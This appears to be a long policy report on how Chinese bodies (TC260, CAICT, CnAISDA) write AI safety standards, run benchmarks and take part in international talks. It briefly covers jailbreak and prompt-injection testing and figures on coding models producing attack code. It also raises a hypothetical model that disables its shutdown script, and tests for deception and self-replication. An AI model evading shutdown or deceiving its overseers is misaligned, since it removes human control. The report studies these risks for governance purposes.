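Labelling requirements for AI-generated content gained more legal force than the chatbot tests. CAC rules of 2019 and 2022 called for labels but gave little technical detail. In 2023 TC260 issued a practice guide on how to apply them. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* classifies this guide, like the draft of TC260-003, as a supporting document for the Interim Measures. In February 2025 labelling became covered by a mandatory standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). Since September 1, 2025, companies have had to follow its methods for explicit labels, which users can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are hidden in the file.

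In TC260-003, the committee urged caution about deception, self-replication and self-modification, and told providers to focus on the danger that people might use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. However, none of the 31 risks in the assessment covers deception or self-replication, so a company could complete it without testing for either.

In May 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China omitted the warning from the first draft of the national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). The final version also omitted it, so the advice did not become a binding requirement.

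The drafters gave no reason, but the format of the final standard suggests one. For each requirement, the reference appendix sets out an evaluation method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance. An instruction to "exercise caution" is hard to fit into that format, and in 2024 there was no agreed test for self-replication. This can be only part of the explanation, because the drafters could have written 50 questions about chemical weapons as easily as 50 about separatism. CSET's translators concluded that the draft was primarily about stopping AI from producing content that the Party finds objectionable, which suggests that extreme risks were a lower priority.

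A clause can drop out of a standard for reasons that have little to do with how seriously officials take the problem. Between the October 2023 draft and the final TC260-003, the committee added a requirement that companies assess the security of their supply of chips and software. It remained in the May 2024 draft standard but is also missing from the final version of that standard, though Chinese officials had certainly not stopped worrying about American chip controls by 2025.

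### The Framework and the standards system

TC260 linked the Framework to standards in January 2025, when it asked for public comments on a draft AI safety standards system, a plan of the standards China has and those it still needs. An annex maps the plan to the risks in version 1.0 of the Framework, so an engineer can look up which standard is meant to address a given risk. According to SESEC's summary, the plan covers risks in models, data and systems, as well as network, physical, cognitive and ethical risks in how people use AI.

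By then TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, one technical document and three practice guides. It was working on one mandatory standard, six recommended ones and another guide. The technical document is probably TC260-003. If so, the committee did not count the Framework among its standards work, although the CAC later called version 2.0 a technical document. The Framework may be better understood as a plan for standards than as an early draft of one.

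GB/T 45654-2025, the most important AI safety standard now in use in China, descends from TC260-003 and seems to have had little to do with the Framework. When version 1.0 of the Framework appeared, SESEC expected new Chinese standards to follow its basic elements largely within months. GB/T 45654-2025 appeared seven months later, but its references include the Interim Measures, the labelling guide and three other standards, and not the Framework. This is largely because the authorities had published the standard's first draft four months before the Framework existed.

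The Framework's influence is more likely to appear in standards that TC260 began later. Sheehan reports that Working Group 9 (WG9), the AI group that the committee set up in 2026, is now working on many of the standards based on the risks in version 2.0.

### Working Group 9 and standards on frontier risks

Before 2026, AI safety was mainly the job of a TC260 group on emerging technologies that also handled subjects such as quantum computing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the leaders of the group that took over this work. Zhou Bowen is the chairman, and the four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a national centre that evaluates information technology security. Having Wei Kai as a vice-chair gives CAICT a formal role in deciding which AI standards TC260 writes, which is a more direct influence than publishing white papers.

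TC260 has asked WG9 to survey existing AI security standards, propose an overall structure and develop new standards, according to SESEC. At the group's first meeting, on March 31, 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Six weeks later, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at the group's second meeting, in Shanghai, as Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports.

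WG9 comes closest to frontier risks in its work on AI agents. Agent safety was one of six priorities for AI safety standards in TC260's 2026 work plan. In a report on agent safety, TC260 proposed eight new standards and prioritized six for the next year or two. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that the report deals mainly with practical problems such as data leaks and agents that use tools without permission. The report also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggest some concern about loss of control. The first result is likely to be a general security framework for agents.

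Few Chinese standards are therefore devoted to frontier risks, and none that SESEC, CSET or Concordia AI describes is in force or waiting to take effect. One related standard, the mandatory standard on agent security that the CAC proposed, is being drafted, but it covers ordinary security at least as much as loss of control. The eight standards in the agent report are proposals, and some of them may be among the 16 that WG9 discussed in May. TC260's emergency response guidelines mention frontier risks briefly, but they are a guide. There could be more drafts, because TC260 often publishes its texts late.

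Official interest has grown faster than the number of standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported in April 2025 that plans for technical standards had begun to include frontier risks. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI. Standards take time even when the drafters know what they want. The chatbot tests took 20 months to go from a finished technical document to a national standard in force. At that pace, tests based on version 3.0 of the Framework would not take effect until about May 2028, and drafters of tests for deceptive models would first have to agree on what to measure.

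### From a CAICT committee to the recommendation rules

CAICT's influence on binding rules is easiest to trace in the regulation of recommendation algorithms, which determine the news, videos and products people see online. Sheehan (2024) worked backwards from the final rules to find where their terms and requirements came from. One requirement lets users turn off personalised recommendations.

The process began with the Party's anger at Toutiao, a news app whose founder had said it needed no editor-in-chief. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads in practice, to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT ran the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee brought together academics, think tanks and the big internet platforms to work on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes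 and the detection of illegal content.

In its first year the committee drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data and respect their right to choose. It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 the alliance had turned these into a certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation systems. The certificate did not fully protect companies legally, but it gave them some idea of what regulators would want.

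The idea of choice then became more precise. In December 2019 the CAC issued broad rules on online content, telling platforms to respect users' right to make selections without explaining what this meant. A year later the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms among the subjects that needed legal rules. The CAC published a draft regulation in August 2021 and the final version that December. Since March 2022 users have had the right to switch off personalised recommendations and to delete the tags platforms use to describe them.

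There is good evidence that CAICT took part in preparing the regulation. The CAC commissioned the work, the committee studied the relevant technology, and it finished its first year well before the agency wrote the rule. The evidence that CAICT invented the right to choose is much weaker. The CAC had picked the subject, and its own content rules used similar words at about the same time as the pledge, so the idea may have come from the regulator. Sheehan thinks the committee let the CAC learn about the technology and try out possible rules, and gave outsiders a preview of what was coming.

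This early view of possible regulation is useful to foreigners regardless of who had the idea first. In September 2023 the same alliance founded a committee on AI safety and security under Shi Lin, the CAICT director who had led the earlier committee. That December it previewed a new framework for managing AI risks. Sheehan suggests watching such committees and their certificates for signs of future regulation.

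### Why matching words do not prove influence

When a phrase appears in a CAICT report and then in a later regulation, the regulator did not necessarily take it from CAICT, since both may have copied a more senior source. Xi said in 2018 that China must ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. In 2021 an expert committee connected to the science ministry wrote that humans should keep control over AI. Any later call for "controllable" AI could come from either source, or from the many documents that repeat them.

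Even an unusual phrase shared by an advisory text and a regulation can be misleading evidence of influence. The CAC's 2022 regulation on deepfakes uses the term "deep synthesis" throughout instead of "deepfake". The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, promoted it in a May 2020 report. Tencent wanted a neutral name that would not stigmatise a promising business. The term almost certainly came from Tencent, but Sheehan could not establish whether the company lobbied for it or the drafters picked it up on their own. It is also unclear whether Tencent got the regulation it wanted, because it had argued for restraint and the regulation covered a much wider range of AI-made content than the face-swapping videos that had first worried officials.

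A similar design doesn't prove where a rule came from either. The CAC's algorithm registry resembles one that the legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for in 2016, but it also resembles New York City's public list of the algorithms its agencies use, which one expert mentioned to the CAC during the drafting. Chinese authorities had also long kept registers of other things, such as websites and construction projects. Any or all of these could have been the model.

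Lists of drafters are more useful evidence than shared vocabulary, though they can also mislead. CESI and CNCERT are among the drafting organisations of both TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025, which helps explain why the numbers barely changed. Both texts also list a Shi Lin among their individual drafters. This could be the CAICT director, which would mean that CAICT contributed to the chatbot tests. But CAICT is not listed as a drafting organisation for either text, and the drafter may be someone else with the same name.

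Sheehan's strongest case for influence involves a magazine article rather than a think tank. The article, published in September 2020, caused a public outcry by describing how food delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers to ride through red lights. The final 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms protect workers when algorithms set their hours and pay, a subject with no obvious connection to the CAC's usual work on online content. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the article was the reason for this protection. There is no comparable account of CAICT's part in the regulation from anyone involved in drafting it.

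## CAICT's testing, certification and industry commitments

CAICT also influences companies more directly, by testing their AI models and organising their safety pledges. This work is the main reason for a foreign laboratory to talk to it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey by the research group IAPS, compares Chinese institutions with the AI safety institutes that the United States and Britain set up in 2023, and recommends CAICT as a partner on evaluations in particular.

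### The Fangsheng platform

CAICT has tested other organisations' AI systems since 2018. It calls its current platform Fangsheng, after the earliest standard measure in Chinese history, and published it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Tianjin University and a state laboratory. Fangsheng appears to be the third version of a system CAICT launched in 2022. It tests models' capabilities and products' readiness for commercial use, as well as safety. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax.

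Companies choose whether to take part in the tests. Several experts told the IAPS researchers that an important reason to take part is that a good score helps a company sell its product. The tests are separate from the security assessment that companies must complete before registering a public chatbot.

CAICT developed the AI Safety Benchmark, the safety part of Fangsheng, with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. A group led by CAICT founded the alliance in 2017, and New America's *Translation*, which presents an earlier pledge by the alliance, describes it as "pseudo-official". The two organisations share staff. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, and Naying Hu, a member of CAICT's safety department, heads a group on the alliance's safety committee, according to an AI Standards Hub profile.

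### What the safety benchmark tests

In 2024 the benchmark had 400,000 Chinese-language questions, some of them involving images or video. CAICT grouped them that August as follows.

| Area | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Social ethics | Bias and discrimination, mental health, physical health, insults and hatred, public order and morality, "AI consciousness" |
| Data security | Personal privacy, company secrets |
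| "Bottom lines and red lines" | Politically sensitive content, illegal content |

In the first round, in early 2024, CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight models, all Chinese except Meta's Llama 2. It gave each model a responsibility score, which is the share of questions answered accurately and appropriately, and a safety score, which also counts refusals. A model that refused every question would score 100 percent for safety and zero for responsibility, so the safety score means little on its own.

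CAICT later began testing how well models resist attacks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into material the model reads. CAICT reported that by January 2026 the benchmark had more than a million test items, over 20 attack methods and over 30 types of risk. Version 2.0 of the framework also has a heading for frontier risks.

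The items most closely related to loss of control come under "AI consciousness" and test for "anti-human inclinations" and what the IAPS survey translates as "appeals for rights". Jeff Ding translated the second phrase as "Appeal for power" in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 review of three Chinese benchmarks. The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" are both pronounced *quanli*, and CAICT's chart contained other misprints, so CAICT may have meant a test for power-seeking. The IAPS researchers think "rights" is more likely, because Chinese legal scholars use the same phrase for AI systems that ask humans for rights.

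On either reading, the items seem to measure what a model writes about itself and about people. A model could pass by expressing warm feelings towards humanity and still disable a script meant to shut it down. A test of loss of control would have to give the model a task, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave.

### Political content and severe risk

CAICT does not break down the benchmark's million items by subject, so it is impossible to calculate how many concern politics. None of the 12 categories in the first round was explicitly political, though "public order and morality" may have included some political questions. One category covered dangerous chemicals, another covered anti-human tendencies, and the other nine covered more ordinary problems, such as pornography, gender bias and intellectual property. The August 2024 outline, however, explicitly lists politically sensitive content.

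In a November 2025 report, summarised by AI Safety in China, CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. Yu had warned publicly in July that advanced AI could help people misuse such weapons, so the omission does not mean that CAICT's leaders are unaware of the danger.

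CAICT's concern with content extends to new kinds of model. Together with Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, it examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that 6 percent of these reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which CAICT and Ant called a "new type of content security risk". At least in this test, CAICT and Ant were checking the reasoning for sensitive content, whereas many Western researchers read a model's reasoning to find out whether it is planning to deceive them.

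Other Chinese institutions test for severe risks much more thoroughly than CAICT does. In July 2025, according to AI Safety in China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a study that tested 18 models for signs of dangerous abilities such as self-replication, strategic deception and helping with biological or chemical weapons. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) covers 94 kinds of risk, including catastrophic and existential ones, and evaluates more than twenty models. China therefore has people who can run such tests, and CAICT's different emphasis probably reflects the needs of its ministry and participating companies.

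### The coding tests

CAICT's best published evidence on a serious risk concerns cyberattacks. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

The full results came out that November. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts when they asked for malicious programs in ordinary language. Of the models' outputs, 9.5 percent could have caused real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced prompt attacks. When CAICT told them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted only 53.7 percent of the time.

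These figures are valuable because they come from a state institute and cover leading Chinese developers, whereas most of the alarming cases in its January 2026 report are American. Foreign laboratories measure the same danger, so the two sides could compare methods. However, the percentages depend heavily on which prompts CAICT chose, and they do not measure how much harm an attacker could do to a well-defended network.

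CAICT more often withholds names. For example, it reported that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200 percent under attack, but it did not identify the model. The figure is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 1 to 3 percent and a rise from 20 to 60 percent are both 200 percent increases.

Ding found in 2025 that CAICT released safety benchmark results every quarter, while the developers of two other well-known Chinese safety benchmarks had hardly updated theirs. He initially criticised CAICT for narrowing its tests, because its results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, but withdrew the criticism after finding its coding assessments. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The programme included AI smartphones, agents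 and model development platforms.

### The safety commitments

In December 2024 the China AI Industry Alliance published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, a set of voluntary pledges. The first signatories were 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek.

The companies made six promises. They would set up safety teams and manage risk throughout a model's life, and have specialists attack their models before release to find weaknesses. They would protect training data and users' data, secure the hardware and software that AI runs on, and tell the public about their models' abilities and limits. They would also research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

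Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares the pledges with those that 16 mostly Western companies made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese text goes further on data security and open-source models. But the Seoul signatories agreed to define thresholds of unacceptable risk and to plan what to do if a model crossed one, while the Chinese companies promised only to set "realistic" baselines of their own. Singer suggests that such thresholds may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

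CAICT led a revision of the pledges in July 2025, when CnAISDA adopted them as its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation. AI Safety in China judged that the revision put slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, because the sixth commitment now includes preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. However, the new text is weaker on loss of control, because the same commitment no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements", agents or robots.

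By then 22 companies had signed the alliance's pledges, and the number was unchanged in January 2026. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round, but it is unclear what it was absent from. The July text came from institutes and lists no companies, and AI Safety in China describes the five newcomers on the alliance's website as joining the original 17.

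CAICT also asked the signatories to disclose what they had done. In July 2025, 18 of them did so, and CAICT presented their disclosures on a website as 43 examples of good practice. The topics include how safety teams are structured, how companies test their models by attacking them, and emergency plans. AI Safety in China described the entries as "relatively generic", with little detail about individual companies.

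Nobody appears to have checked the disclosures. CAICT announced in July 2025 that it would use testing and verification to put the commitments into practice, but its report six months later still described such testing as something the industry could do in future to ensure that disclosures were true. Compliance with the Seoul commitments has also been patchy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers, which says that none of the Chinese companies that signed them had fulfilled them.

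The pledges may still matter if they turn into something firmer, as the alliance's early work on recommendation algorithms did. For now, they give CAICT a reason to ask 22 companies about their safety practices and the companies a reason to reply.

### A second benchmark and an ethics-review centre

In July 2026 another state body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, announced its own safety benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The centre and CAICT are separate institutes under MIIT, and Chen does not mention CAICT. CAICT could have joined as a partner, but there is no evidence that it did.

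The centre plans to test content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Its benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's chatbot tests, so the centre is probably using TC260's list. If so, the benchmark would help companies comply with existing requirements but add little on loss of control.

The centre justified the project by arguing that current frameworks do not meet the complex needs of safety governance. Those frameworks presumably include CAICT's, which had been running for two years. CAICT complains in its January 2026 report that the industry has no agreed test methods or data, so results from different organisations are hard to compare. A second MIIT benchmark could worsen this problem unless the two institutes coordinate. Foreigners should not assume that CAICT's methods are the ministry's only ones, or that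 they will become the national standard.

CAICT is moving from testing models to reviewing their ethics. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that CAICT intended to speed up work in the second half of 2026 on a technology ethics service centre that would review AI projects and advise companies. A year earlier, MIIT and other agencies had published draft measures on managing and providing services for AI ethics, so CAICT seems to be preparing for a role under its own ministry's rules. Companies might pay attention to advice from the people who will later review their projects, but the reviewers might find it awkward to reject a project they had helped design.

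### What CAICT brings to a technical exchange

CAICT has repeatedly tested dozens of commercial models, so it can offer a foreign laboratory experience that few university groups have. Its staff know which attacks succeed against Chinese models and how to grade answers in Chinese. Its coding tests, with more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, would be a good starting point for cooperation, since both sides worry about cyberattacks and can check whether code works. Political content would be much less suitable, because the two sides disagree about which answers are correct.

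CAICT anticipated this difficulty in a 2023 paper on large models. The paper recommended that experts from different countries jointly explore testing methods while respecting each side's cultural diversity and "political security". In practice, this would probably mean sharing tests for hacking or data leaks and leaving each country to judge political speech for itself.

Contact with Chinese developers may be worth more than the methods. CAICT already deals with Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek through the alliance, so it can bring them into a discussion and pass on foreign ideas as advice on good practice. In 2024 it worked with Concordia AI to collect examples of how companies manage frontier risks. The topics included testing for dangerous abilities, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft, and policies, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, that require stronger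 safeguards for more capable models.

CAICT can also pass its findings directly to MIIT, though the CAC still leads on binding rules. A foreign partner can reasonably expect CAICT to explain how a test works and which companies might adopt it.

### Reasons to doubt the results

Outsiders cannot check most of CAICT's findings. A foreign laboratory would need the questions, the grading rules and the name of the model to reproduce a score. CAICT has good reason to keep some questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass them, but it could release a sample or let an independent group repeat part of a test. Anonymous results also put little pressure on developers whose models do badly, because customers cannot tell which companies they are.

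CAICT's conflicts of interest extend to its AI tests. Companies volunteer their models, help to build the benchmark and sign the pledges that CAICT promotes. Fewer might register if the tests became too hard. CAICT sells other testing services, but it is unclear how much, if anything, companies pay for an AI safety test. Cooperation with companies can also affect particular assessments. For example, Ant Group, which helped to examine DeepSeek's model, is also an AI company and has signed the same pledges.

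None of this shows that CAICT has falsified a result. The poor ratings it gave coding models suggest it is willing to publish unfavorable findings, at least about models that anyone can download and test. It may be more cautious about a closed model that a company submitted voluntarily.

### American action against CAICT's laboratories

The United States has already moved to exclude CAICT as a tester in another field. Phones and other devices that emit radio waves need approval from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which relies on tests by laboratories it recognises. In May 2025 the FCC adopted rules against recognising laboratories that a "foreign adversary" government owns or controls. That September, the FCC (2025) named 11 such laboratories, including CAICT and its department Telecommunication Technology Labs. CAICT's recognition had expired and it had not sought renewal.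 The department was still recognised, and the FCC began proceedings to withdraw its recognition.

The department had been testing equipment for the American market since 2007, and its work had contributed to thousands of approvals. In a notice to the laboratory, the FCC pointed out that some of these approvals were for equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two companies it later put on its list of security risks.

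The laboratory argued that the case was political and discriminatory. It said it followed the international quality standard for laboratories, had never leaked a client's information and posed no threat to American security. It also confirmed that it was wholly state-owned, which was enough to disqualify it under the new rules. The FCC withdrew recognition with immediate effect on February 12, 2026, in its *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), which does not identify any faulty or dishonest tests.

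Urbach (2026) reports that the FCC withdrew recognition from four Chinese laboratories that month, including the Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications, which uses CAICT's internet domain. Shepardson (2026) reports that the restrictions had barred 23 laboratories by April, but that about 75 percent of electronics were still tested in China. On April 30 the FCC (2026) voted to propose a much broader ban on laboratories in countries that have no agreement with the United States to recognise each other's tests. The ban would also affect private Chinese laboratories, but would change little for CAICT.

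The FCC's decisions apply to radio equipment and do not prevent American researchers from discussing AI tests with CAICT. But they show how an American regulator would probably treat a CAICT certificate for an AI model, since ownership alone was enough to disqualify the laboratory. Cooperation on Fangsheng is further complicated because the US government put BAAI, which helped publish the platform, on its Entity List in March 2025. The list restricts American trade and technology transfers. AI Frontiers notes that it does not forbid non-commercial contact but is likely to discourage it.

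Other foreign organisations have been more willing to work with CAICT. In July 2025 the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the British Standards Institution issued an initiative on open-source AI safety with it, according to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). The partners called for safety standards, secure infrastructure, responsible use and international collaboration. Organisations can agree on these principles without trusting CAICT's test results. An action plan released at the same conference in Shanghai goes further by proposing that countries recognise each other's AI safety tests.

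## Who attended which talks

Most international talks are private, so outsiders learn who took part from delegation lists, official announcements and organisers' reports. These records show CICIR mainly in talks on cybersecurity and nuclear weapons. They show CAICT in international standards work and in CnAISDA, the network that represents China to foreign AI safety institutes. TC260 rarely appears under its own name. Published accounts of US-China government talks on AI mention none of the three.

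### CICIR's cybersecurity dialogue with CSIS

CICIR's longest exchange with Americans on technology began in 2009, when it started the Sino-US Cybersecurity Dialogue with CSIS in Washington. CSIS classes the series as Track 1.5 and counts ten formal meetings and several informal ones. Officials and scholars from both countries attended. They explained how each government divides responsibility for cybersecurity and tried to clear up misunderstandings. They also looked for shared norms and confidence-building measures, such as emergency contacts, that make one country less likely to misread the other.

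The two institutes also ran simulated crises. The Guardian reported in April 2012 that American and Chinese officials had taken part in two the year before. In the first, each side described what it would do if a sophisticated virus hit its computers, and in the second, what it would do if it knew the attack had come from the other side.

The institutes published a joint statement in 2012, but only governments could make commitments. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime with a hotline. Six years of meetings between the institutes may have helped officials understand each other's positions. But Beijing had a more pressing reason to settle, because the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with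 hacking in 2014 and was threatening sanctions shortly before the agreement.

As a host, CICIR had more influence over this dialogue than an ordinary participant would. Its tie to the MSS probably made it more useful to the Americans, who wanted to reach people who knew about Chinese cyber operations. CICIR researchers also join talks that others organise, as Liu Chong did at the nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024. On AI, CICIR is better known for its publications than for hosting dialogues.

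### The ministries at Geneva

The official AI talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024 were a meeting of ministries. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side, and officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. MIIT and the CAC took part, but CAICT and TC260, which they direct, did not. Sheehan's list of participants includes the Party's foreign affairs commission, which reportedly reads CICIR's work, but not the MSS.

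CAICT engineers may have written briefing papers for MIIT's officials, since ministries keep such institutes partly for that purpose, but no public evidence shows that they did. The meeting gave technical experts little follow-up work. The two governments issued no joint statement. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology.

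### The digital economy dialogue of October 2025

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) has one of the most detailed recent lists of participants. The committee, an American non-profit, held the dialogue's eighth round with the China-US Green Fund in Beijing from October 28 to 31, 2025. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led an American delegation of eight. The others included investors, an insurance executive, a Stanford researcher and a technology industry lobbyist.

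Xu Lin, the Green Fund's chairman, led the Chinese delegation. Its members came from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trade associations for semiconductors and electronics, and several companies. No delegate listed CAICT, CICIR or TC260 as an affiliation. The AI governance specialists from Tsinghua University included Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng, who both help run its Institute for AI International Governance. Xiao is also deputy director of CISS, Brookings' partner in the AI dialogue.

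The missing names are stronger evidence of absence for CAICT and CICIR than for TC260. CAICT and CICIR employ people full time, so their researchers would normally list them as employers. But a professor or executive on the Chinese list could sit in one of TC260's working groups without the list showing it.

CAICT did not attend, even though much of the AI discussion concerned its specialty. The participants recommended government talks on AI safety and security focused on "interoperable evaluation and testing methods". Each country would keep its own tests but design them so that the other could understand and use the results. The National Committee reports that both sides considered this more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. CAICT has tested dozens of Chinese models and could have explained how much its methods differed from American ones.

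The delegations made several other proposals on AI:

- The two governments should agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- Leading laboratories and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control that is shielded from tensions between the governments.
- Both countries should promote "red lines" for AI safety at the United Nations and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.

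The participants also discussed the word *anquan*. They agreed that it does not match what Americans mean by "AI security", a phrase they associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber operations and loss of control. Many researchers would call these "safety" risks. Foreigners' usual worry is almost the reverse, that Chinese speakers mean state security when they talk about AI safety.

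The participants called official contact on digital issues inadequate and described Track II as often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange". People who organise Track II talks have an interest in saying so, though the two-year gap in official AI talks supports the claim. The participants also wanted governments to put more technical experts on their delegations, and CAICT would be an obvious source of them if Beijing took that advice.

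Eleven months later the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI, which the American side expected to cover testing. The Track II participants may have helped, but many other people had made the same suggestion. Washington did not adopt the whole list. The participants had asked both countries to advance a "minimally viable global governance framework", but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted in September 2026 that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

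### Speaking for China in standards bodies

Unlike in Track II talks, staff of semi-official institutes can formally represent China in international standards bodies, depending on the meeting and on who sent them.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many technology standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country joins through one national body, which for China is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). Delegates to a committee's plenary meetings present their national body's position, but members of the working groups that draft texts act in a personal capacity, even though a national body nominated them. The same Chinese engineer could therefore give a personal opinion on a definition in a working group and present China's position on the whole draft in plenary in the same week.

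TC260 is China's counterpart to SC 27, the joint ISO/IEC committee on information security. A separate joint committee, SC 42, handles AI, and its Chinese counterpart belongs to TC28, the information technology committee chaired by an MIIT official. CESI, the MIIT institute that also serves as TC260's secretariat, runs that work. Chinese experts at SC 42 therefore do not necessarily come from the committee that wrote the Framework, even if some people work on both. The division also gives MIIT a stronger position in international AI standards than in China's binding AI rules, where the CAC leads.

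Governments are the full members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and hold the votes. Companies and institutes can join as Sector Members, which lets them submit papers and take part in technical work under their own names. CAICT recently became a Sector Member of ITU-D, the ITU sector that helps countries develop their telecommunications.

In April 2025, the Chinese government submitted a paper to a development advisory group introducing CAICT to its fellow members and describing its plans for taking part (ITU, 2025). The abstract describes CAICT, which already served as an ITU training centre, as one of China's most internationally engaged research institutions. It mentions capacity building and emerging technologies but not AI safety, so it is evidence of CAICT's standing but not of any role in AI talks.

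A foreign delegate can usually tell whether a CAICT expert is speaking for China or for the institute by checking which of them submitted the paper. CAICT can submit papers in its own name as a Sector Member, although MIIT would be unlikely to welcome one that contradicted the government. Even a national position in these bodies covers only the technical text under discussion, so a Chinese vote for an AI testing standard would not oblige China to apply it at home.

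### Why China created CnAISDA

CnAISDA grew out of a problem with China's representation in international AI safety talks. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of Chinese academics to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and China signed the summit's declaration. Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, where the company Zhipu signed the industry commitments.

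By then other governments were setting up AI safety institutes. China did not join the Seoul statement that called for a network of these institutes. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its ten members included the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China had no national institute for them to represent.

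Observers offered DigiChina several explanations. Chinese agencies might have been unable to agree on what to create, or the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials might also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The reason is unknown. In February 2025, just before the Paris summit, China presented CnAISDA as its equivalent of an AI safety institute. On its website, CnAISDA describes itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with such bodies abroad.

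### CAICT's place in CnAISDA

The website listed eight members at the launch. Two are universities, Peking University and Tsinghua University. Four are research laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two are CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, a policy institute that, like CAICT, belongs to MIIT.

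MIIT therefore has two institutes in the network, while the CAC and the MSS have none. CAICT appears to have a substantial role. Wei Liang, one of its vice presidents, was announced as a speaker at the Paris launch, along with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua. AI Frontiers names Wei Kai of CAICT among CnAISDA's leaders. But Tsinghua is the hub of the network, as CnAISDA uses the university's address and telephone number and many of its leading figures work there. CnAISDA's main public spokesperson has been Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

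Nobody has explained why CnAISDA doesn't include TC260 or CICIR, but there are plausible reasons. CnAISDA's members do research, test models or study policy, whereas TC260 is a committee whose staff come from other organisations. CICIR has no laboratory, and its link to an intelligence service would make foreign institutes warier of the whole network. Other omissions have no such explanation. DigiChina points out that CnAISDA also left out the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which had opened five months earlier with the kind of mandate one would expect of a member.

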